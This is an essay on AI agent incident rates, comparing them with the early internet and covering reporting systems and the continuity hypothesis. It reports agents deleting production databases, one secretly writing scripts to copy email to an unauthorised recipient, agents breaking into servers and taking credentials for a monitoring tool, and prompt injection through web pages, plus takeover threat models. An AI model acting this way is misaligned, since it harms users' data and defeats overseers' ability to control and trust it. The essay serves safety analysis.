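The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has proposed a scale of warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 0 is normal operation, level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in live systems. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from the summer of 2026 at level 2. The scale is more useful for tracking how far a kind of behaviour has spread than for measuring damage, because at these levels it depends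 on where the behaviour appeared, not on the losses it caused.

A repeated failure is good evidence that safeguards are lagging, because people already knew what could go wrong. The loss of the students' work is a third case, alongside the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. Three cases show that this failure recurs, which gives the concern some support, but they don't show whether it has become rarer per task. The share of incidents that are repeats would be a misleading measure, because it tends to rise as the list of known failures grows, and once every type is on the list, every incident is a repeat. The rate of one particular failure per task avoids this problem.

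**Time to detection.** Recent incidents always seem to come to light quickly, because the ones that will take a year to surface aren't in the data yet. Any November incident known by December, for example, was found within two months. Auditing a random sample of old logs would correct for this by showing how many of the incidents in it somebody had already noticed. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a review of this kind.

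On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a near miss in which one of its agents wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. A hundred such disclosures next year could mean that agents were getting worse or that companies were looking harder. Aviation avoids this problem with equipment that records near misses automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to report them. *New safety data released for June*, from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, describes figures for how often aircraft collision-avoidance systems instruct pilots to climb or descend, per 10,000 flights. A similar figure for agents might be the number of actions that a permission check blocks per 10,000 tasks, provided the check stays the same from year to year.

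### What a clean record proves

A company might reply that its agent has completed 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, called the rule of three. If each task has a chance *r* of serious failure and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

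(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For 30,000 tasks, 3 ÷ 30,000 is 1 in 10,000, so the company can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below that. It can't conclude that the rate is zero, or even very small for an agent in wide use. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that performs a million tasks a day would cause 100 serious failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company would need 3 million tasks without a serious failure.

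The calculation also assumes that people would have noticed any failure. If they notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 1 in 5,000.

Independence is the bigger problem, because copies of one model tend to share its flaws. If the model misunderstands a particular database command, the company can have a perfect record until its customers start to use that command. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample to an effective size:

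*n*(effective) = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of similar tasks in a group, and *ρ* measures how similar the outcomes are within a group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 30,000 tasks came from 300 customers who each repeated much the same task 100 times. The table applies the rule of three to the effective number of tasks, which gives only a rough limit.

| *ρ* | Effective number of tasks | Approximate limit on the failure rate |
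|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even this correction covers only similarities among tasks the agents have already done. A developer can change every copy overnight by updating the model, which makes the old record weaker evidence. Copies can also influence each other directly, as agents did when they shared messages before the Hugging Face break-in. A varied set of tasks is therefore better evidence than a long run of similar ones.

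### Where the data could come from

**Confidential reporting.** In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Partly in response, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes their names and can't punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

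Companies that use agents have the same problem as TWA. An engineer who discovers that a harmless-looking token can delete a disk has little reason to announce it, and a confidential channel would let the next company find out in time. But such a channel wouldn't produce an incident rate. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA itself says its reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) similarly concludes that the data from its own reporting programme are good for finding where risk is concentrated but not for measuring how much it has changed.

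**Mandatory reporting** should capture more of the serious cases, including embarrassing ones. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) describes an Australian plan to make AI companies report incidents with rogue agents to the affected organisation and to the country's signals intelligence agency. Such a law would probably raise the count as soon as it took effect, because a larger share of incidents would be reported, so counts from before and after would not be directly comparable. A duty to report incidents can also make companies less willing to look for them, unless the law requires them to look.

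What such a law covered would depend largely on its definitions. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", meaning significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight without being told to. The practices are mainly for training and testing, so the loss of an ordinary customer's database may not qualify. Eurasia Review argues that reports should use a common format that includes near misses and records the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, how people contained it and the outcome. This would make it easier to match a near miss in one country with an accident in another.

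**Developers' logs** are the only source that records both the tasks that went wrong and the tasks that went well, and an incident rate requires both. However, the logs show what an agent did but often not what followed. A bulk deletion, for example, looks the same in the log whether or not the user wanted it. Developers also have an interest in reporting low numbers, and they have no logs from agents that customers run on their own computers. Outside auditors could address the first two problems by drawing random samples and asking the affected users what happened, but they would need access to private data.

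**Insurance claims** record the cost of a loss, and insurers have a reason to check that the loss was real. NetDiligence's *Cyber Risk Rundown* (2026) advertises a yearly study of cyber incidents based on actual claims. Insurers can also calculate claims per policy, but they don't know how many tasks their customers gave to agents, and claims handlers may never ask whether an agent was involved. Claims data leave out losses below the excess, and large claims can take years to settle. Claims are therefore better suited to measuring severity than to early warning.

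Of the four, independent audits of developers' logs would do the most to show whether serious mistakes are growing faster than use, because the others don't include a count of tasks. Confidential reporting would probably prevent more accidents in the meantime, since a warning is useful even when nobody knows how common the problem is.

### Forecasts that have come due

Another way to test the concern is to check whether predicted failures happened. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, was published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025. It predicted that in mid-2025 agents would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, that stories of bungled tasks would be common online, and that companies would find uses for agents anyway. All three predictions were right, and one such failure came that July, when Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database. The predictions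 were fairly easy to make, though, because Operator had bought the unwanted eggs two months before the scenario was published.

The research firm Forrester made a riskier prediction in October 2025: that during 2026 a company's use of agents would cause a publicly disclosed breach, and that employees would lose their jobs over it. The first half has arguably come true, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing research for OpenAI at the time. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't count, because OpenAI was testing its agents. There has been no public sign of dismissals, so the prediction is at most half right unless that changes before the year ends.

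Neither forecast helps much in judging whether the incident rate is rising. A single breach would have made the first half of Forrester's forecast correct, whether agents performed a million tasks that year or a trillion. A more informative forecast would specify a rate, a type of work and a period, for example that coding agents will cause fewer than one irreversible, unauthorised deletion per 100,000 tasks in the second half of 2027. Scoring it would require audited logs from the developers.

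## Whether conditions today are less safe than in earlier transitions

"Less safe" can mean more harm per use, more harm in total, a more severe worst case, or a weaker ability to notice and correct errors. So even a reliable incident rate for agents wouldn't settle whether conditions are less safe now than when earlier technologies arrived.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people cross a river in rowing boats 100,000 times a year and ten of them drown. A ferry then replaces the boats. It carries 2 million passengers a year and sinks about once every 15 years, drowning 300 people, an average of 20 deaths a year. The ferry is ten times safer per crossing, but twice as many people drown in total, and 300 can drown at once. If the ferry has a radio, rescuers also hear of trouble sooner. Whether the river has become less safe depends on which of these facts one considers.

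### Agents and the early internet

The internet between 1988 and 2001 is the most useful comparison because CERT/CC counted incidents throughout those years. The table compares the internet's record with that of AI agents and marks where data are missing.

| Meaning of "less safe" | Internet, 1988–2001 | AI agents, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm per use | Reported incidents per 10,000 computers: 9.1 in 1990, 1.0 in 1998, 4.2 in 2001. Average loss per incident: **no data** | Incidents per task: **no data**. Average loss per task: **no data** |
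| More harm in total | 52,658 reported incidents in 2001. Total losses: **no reliable data** | 81 recorded cases of real harm from a generative AI system's own actions since 2022. Total losses: **no data** |
| Worse possible event | Largest known: Code Red, about 359,000 computers. Largest possible: **no data** | Among the largest known: the break-in at Hugging Face, 41 production servers. Largest possible: **no data**, and experts disagree |
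| Weaker ability to notice and correct | Military targets noticed about 4% of successful test attacks | OpenAI took nine days to discover one break-in and up to 54 to discover another. Share of failures noticed: **no data** |

Harm per use would be hard to compare even with complete records, because one use could be a computer that stays connected all year and another an agent task that takes ten minutes. A fairer measure might be the share of users who suffer a serious loss in a year, but there are no good figures for that in either period.

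The 4% comes from tests in which the Defense Information Systems Agency attacked US military computers. By 1996, according to the US General Accounting Office, about 24,700 of its 38,000 attacks had succeeded, and the targeted organisations had detected only 988 of those. AI companies have also missed break-ins by their own agents, but they had records to search afterwards. Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* reports that Anthropic found three by searching 141,006 test runs. Few organisations in the 1990s kept logs that would have allowed such a search.

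### The case that conditions are worse

Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen argues that past technological revolutions are poor guides to this one because AI differs from the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet in its speed, scale, persistence, economic impact and accountability. She says such comparisons create a false sense of security by suggesting that people already know how to handle another big change. According to Cybernews, she adds that leading experts give five different answers about whether and when anyone can solve alignment. She also says governments have too few technical staff and too little insight into the most advanced systems, including unreleased ones.

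Rosen's strongest point about accidents is perhaps that outsiders have little insight into AI systems. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, so outsiders had little chance to examine it first. Even for models that companies plan to release, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* in The New Indian Express reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testing time has shrunk from five weeks to five days. Rosen's most alarming example, that US forces nearly boarded a ship because of an intelligence report AI had invented, is weaker because Cybernews gives no source for it other than her.

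If past revolutions are poor guides to this one, they also can't be used as evidence that it is more dangerous. Rosen's argument removes a reason to expect this transition to be safe, but anyone who thinks conditions are worse today still has to identify something about agents that makes conditions worse. There are four main candidates.

People depend on computer networks much more now than in 1988, when the Morris worm disrupted universities and laboratories, most of which could manage without their network for a few days. Agents now work inside cloud services and businesses that other people rely on every hour. The difference from 2001 is smaller, because companies were already trading online by then and Code Red cost them money.

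Attackers have been present from the start. In *How a French philosopher's warnings about speed and power*, kolaking reports that criminals have already used agents for extortion and to break into banks and government agencies. They can also turn someone else's agent against its owner by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. But the early internet had attackers too. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, traced a 75-cent accounting error to an intruder who was selling what he found to the KGB.

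Speed was also a problem before agents. The Slammer worm infected most of its victims in ten minutes, but someone had to write it. An agent can do damage at that pace while carrying out a routine request, so people who would never have released a worm can now cause a very fast accident.

When many companies build on the same few models, one flaw can affect all of them. Similarly, the Code Red worm could infect so many computers in 2001 because they all ran the same Microsoft software. AI developers can also share weak points outside their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed hacking incidents in security tests that a single contractor, Irregular, had overseen, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that his company had set up the tests' isolation wrongly because of a misunderstanding,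 and that it fixed the fault within a day. A customer who used two of these developers to spread the risk would probably not have known that they shared a contractor.

### The case that they are better or similar

When the Morris worm struck, no organisation was responsible for coordinating the response. Most countries now have a national team for such emergencies and laws against breaking into computers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that most high-risk industries already have strict rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. A hospital, for example, still has the same duties to its patients when it lets an agent do the work.

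They compare aviation with social media to show when companies have a reason to be careful. After a plane crash, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so the companies that make it have felt less pressure. In this respect, many accidents with agents look more like plane crashes. The day after PocketOS lost its database, its founder publicly named the coding tool, the model and the hosting company. Early car makers faced less pressure, because for decades people didn't consider safety to be the manufacturer's responsibility.

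Developers can also change a hosted model, which runs on their own computers, for every customer at once. In 2001, Microsoft had to rely on each server's owner to install the fix for the Code Red worm. Agents can leave a detailed log of their actions, and even minor failures now attract worldwide attention.

*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, rejects the idea that AI is a break with history. It accepts that the record of earlier inventions would be much less reassuring if AI were truly different, but finds no good evidence that it is. However, the record it refers to is that earlier inventions did not cause widespread job losses or social instability, which could be true and still tell us little about accidents.

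Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, combines the two positions. He compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology, because the harm could be global and irreversible, but he also observes that societies eventually learned to govern earlier disruptive technologies. Societies took 36 years to learn to govern steamboat boilers.

### The continuity hypothesis

Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic mainly because of what they call the *continuity hypothesis*, which holds that dangerous behaviour will appear in small, visible failures before it causes severe harm. If this is true, a run of minor incidents is partly good news, because it gives people a chance to respond.

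Cotra and Narayanan debated the hypothesis in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Narayanan gave three reasons for it. First, he expected progress to be gradual by default. Second, he thought researchers could make it more gradual by measuring the right things and by letting society build up an "immune system" against weaker models before stronger ones arrive. Third, he argued that without the hypothesis, policymakers would have to take costly precautions against dangers that might come without warning. The third reason is grounds for hoping the hypothesis is true, but not evidence for it.

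Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worried that companies might use AI mainly to speed up their own AI research. In that case, outsiders would see few early failures before facing a far more capable system. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed AI systems would have to learn much of what they need from real use. But he said his views would change substantially if companies began to let AI systems handle procurement, move large sums and do the work of team leaders. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei has since written that AI is helping to build its successors at Anthropic. That is a step towards Cotra's scenario, but it falls short of the broad authority Narayanan described.

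After the break-in at Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had neglected the risks of testing and expected too much caution from companies. They also wrote that they had underplayed *jaggedness*, the tendency of AI systems to be very good at some things and poor at others, and had therefore underestimated how quickly agents could improve at hacking. The admission about testing qualifies their earlier position, quoted in TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders*, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it.

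They still think recent events support the continuity hypothesis, because the misbehaviour was discovered before it did serious harm. The fierce public reaction to fairly small harms also supports their view.

The mistake about jaggedness seems more damaging to the hypothesis than they allow. If an agent's abilities improve unevenly, failures in one area may give no warning about another. An agent that books the wrong flight gives its user little reason to expect that it can break into a server. The known cases are also a biased sample, because the agents that people catch are the ones that hid their traces badly. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers quickly tightened their test systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what agents can do.

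Narayanan and Kapoor also expected unreliable systems to fail in unimportant work before anyone trusted them with important work. A cautious organisation would introduce an agent this way, but the PocketOS agent reached the production database during a routine task, without anyone deciding to trust it with important work. Narayanan's expectation of gradual change depends on such obstacles to deployment. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that bottlenecks between better AI and its effects would spread those effects over decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both this prediction and the claim that controlling agents is enough without aligning them.

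The continuity hypothesis predicts that small failures will come before large ones, but not how much time will separate them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks a swarm of agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If that happened in 2027, the small failure would have come first, but people would have had about a year to prepare, compared with the sixteen years that general protection against internet worms took.

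### Withdrawing a model

B. Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, an Indian engineering university, told Warrier (2026), in *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity*, that OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time by turning off the computers. He said it chose not to because restarting them would have been costly. He is probably right that OpenAI had the power to do this, but a developer also has to know there is a reason to shut its agents down, and OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after the attack had ended. The New Indian Express also reports that agents later obtained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, along with credentials for the tool meant to monitor its security, so developers can't assume that their controls will stay out of an agent's reach.

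Developers have almost no way to withdraw an openly released model. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computer, and the developer can't delete the copies. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each owner has to install it, as with Code Red. Narayanan conceded a similar point to Cotra when they discussed whether to pause development if AI systems could help amateurs make smallpox. He said a pause would matter only if open models were well behind the best closed ones.

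Society would not necessarily be safer without open models. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, its staff used an open one. Some safeguards also work on both open and hosted models, such as limited access tokens and delayed deletions. Cybernews reports that major American banks have begun to block outside agents from using their services. Central control does offer a safety advantage, but only for hosted models and only against problems the developer has noticed.

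### Heeding a warning

The continuity hypothesis is reassuring only if people act on the small failures. Some companies have done so. Railway changed its API within about a week. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", disclosed six more cases and announced a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. OpenAI also said that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer".

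Attention has not always produced action, though. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, his post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives drew more than 90 million views. The same month, President Trump called the industry's safety warnings a "hoax", Hindustan Times reports. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the public and its institutions have not absorbed the existing evidence.

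The internet's history is also discouraging, because it fits the continuity hypothesis well. The Morris worm was a small, widely publicised failure that experts understood within days, but thirteen years later Code Red exploited the same type of flaw.

So far the pattern with agents looks similar. Companies that suffer an embarrassing failure tend to fix their own product quickly, but other companies seem much less likely to change theirs in response. Replit's troubles, for example, didn't lead Railway to protect its API.

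### Speed and undoing

Those who think conditions are worse often treat speed as dangerous in itself, but it matters mainly when people can't reverse what an agent has done. Roughly,

lasting damage = harmful actions per minute × minutes until someone stops them × share that nobody can undo

In a hypothetical example, an employee wrongly deletes one file a minute for ten minutes, and half of the files can't be recovered, so five are lost for good. An agent that wrongly deletes 100 files a minute for the same ten minutes removes 1,000, but if the system keeps copies of all but 0.5% of them, only five are lost for good. If an agent makes mistakes 100 times as fast as a person, the share that can't be undone must therefore be 100 times smaller to keep the permanent loss the same.

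The Mythic Society, a historical association in Bengaluru, did not have complete backups of its work. The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* describes how Claude Code was clearing a software cache for the society's project to record old inscriptions when a quoting error turned its command into one that deleted files. The agent took four minutes to detect the deletion, and when it tried to stop the command, its own safety system blocked the attempt twice. The project lost about 15% of its records, including photographs of temples and hero stones, and the society is now spending 1.5 million rupees on better backups. With complete backups, it would have lost little more than the time needed to restore the files.

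Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can make a stranger forget private data, and once 15 systems had installed the malicious file from Anthropic's agent, removing it from the library was no longer enough. Speed is dangerous for such actions because it leaves people less time to intervene. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes the related point that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise correct response ineffective. A compulsory waiting period before an agent sends an email or payment would help, but it would also remove some of the benefit of using an agent.

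### Judging a transition that isn't over

The imaginary ferry would probably have no drownings in its first five years. It might then seem far safer than the rowing boats, but one sinking would change the figures completely. AI agents have been in general use for about two years, and their record is a similarly poor guide to rare disasters.

Safeguard delays are also hard to compare, because the delay for internet worms has ended, after 16 years, while the delay for agents is probably still growing. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database in July 2025, so the delay for that type of failure had reached 17 months by December 2026. Statisticians call an unfinished duration like this *right-censored*. The shorter figure doesn't show that people are fixing agents more quickly. The fair comparison is with the internet in April 1990, 17 months after the Morris worm, when general protection against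 worms was still years away.

Comparisons of the worst case can mislead in a different way, by setting something people fear against something that happened. Amodei has warned that a cleverer swarm of agents than the one in July could seize much of the internet within a year. Comparing that warning with Code Red makes agents look far more dangerous, but people also had fears about the internet that were not realised. In May 1998 seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could make the internet unusable in 30 minutes. Nobody did so, and it is still hard to say whether the reason was good defences, luck or a lack of motive.

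Hindsight also makes the past look more orderly. Historians know that the Morris worm mattered and can leave out the many early scares that led nowhere. People in 2026 have a long list of alarming incidents and cannot tell which will look important in twenty years.

### Four answers

There is no good basis for saying whether agents cause more or less harm per use than the early internet did. An agent surely makes more errors per task than an email program did in 1995, but most of those errors do little harm, and the records are inadequate for comparing losses.

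Agents have probably done less harm in total than the internet had by 2001. Their largest known accidents each affected one company and its customers, while the Code Red worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers in a day. The harm from agents could grow quickly as more people use them for important work, and some of the harm already done may still be unknown.

The worst possible event is probably worse now than in earlier transitions. The difference is clear compared with 1988 and somewhat less clear compared with 2001. Most of it comes from society's greater dependence on connected systems, which would also make a human attacker more dangerous. People disagree about how much agents add. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if companies build AI as fast as they can, while Lahav thinks the probability of human extinction by 2030 is very close to zero. Neither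 estimate is based on a record of similar events. Even without a takeover, the worst event could be worse than before, because an agent with the wrong access could interrupt services that hardly anyone needed in 1988.

Errors in hosted agents are easier to notice and correct than errors were in the 1990s, provided the developers keep logs and read them. For open models that people run themselves, correction still depends on each owner, much as it did in 2001. Even OpenAI, which had better tools than any network administrator had then, did not apply its monitoring to the tests that turned out to need it most.
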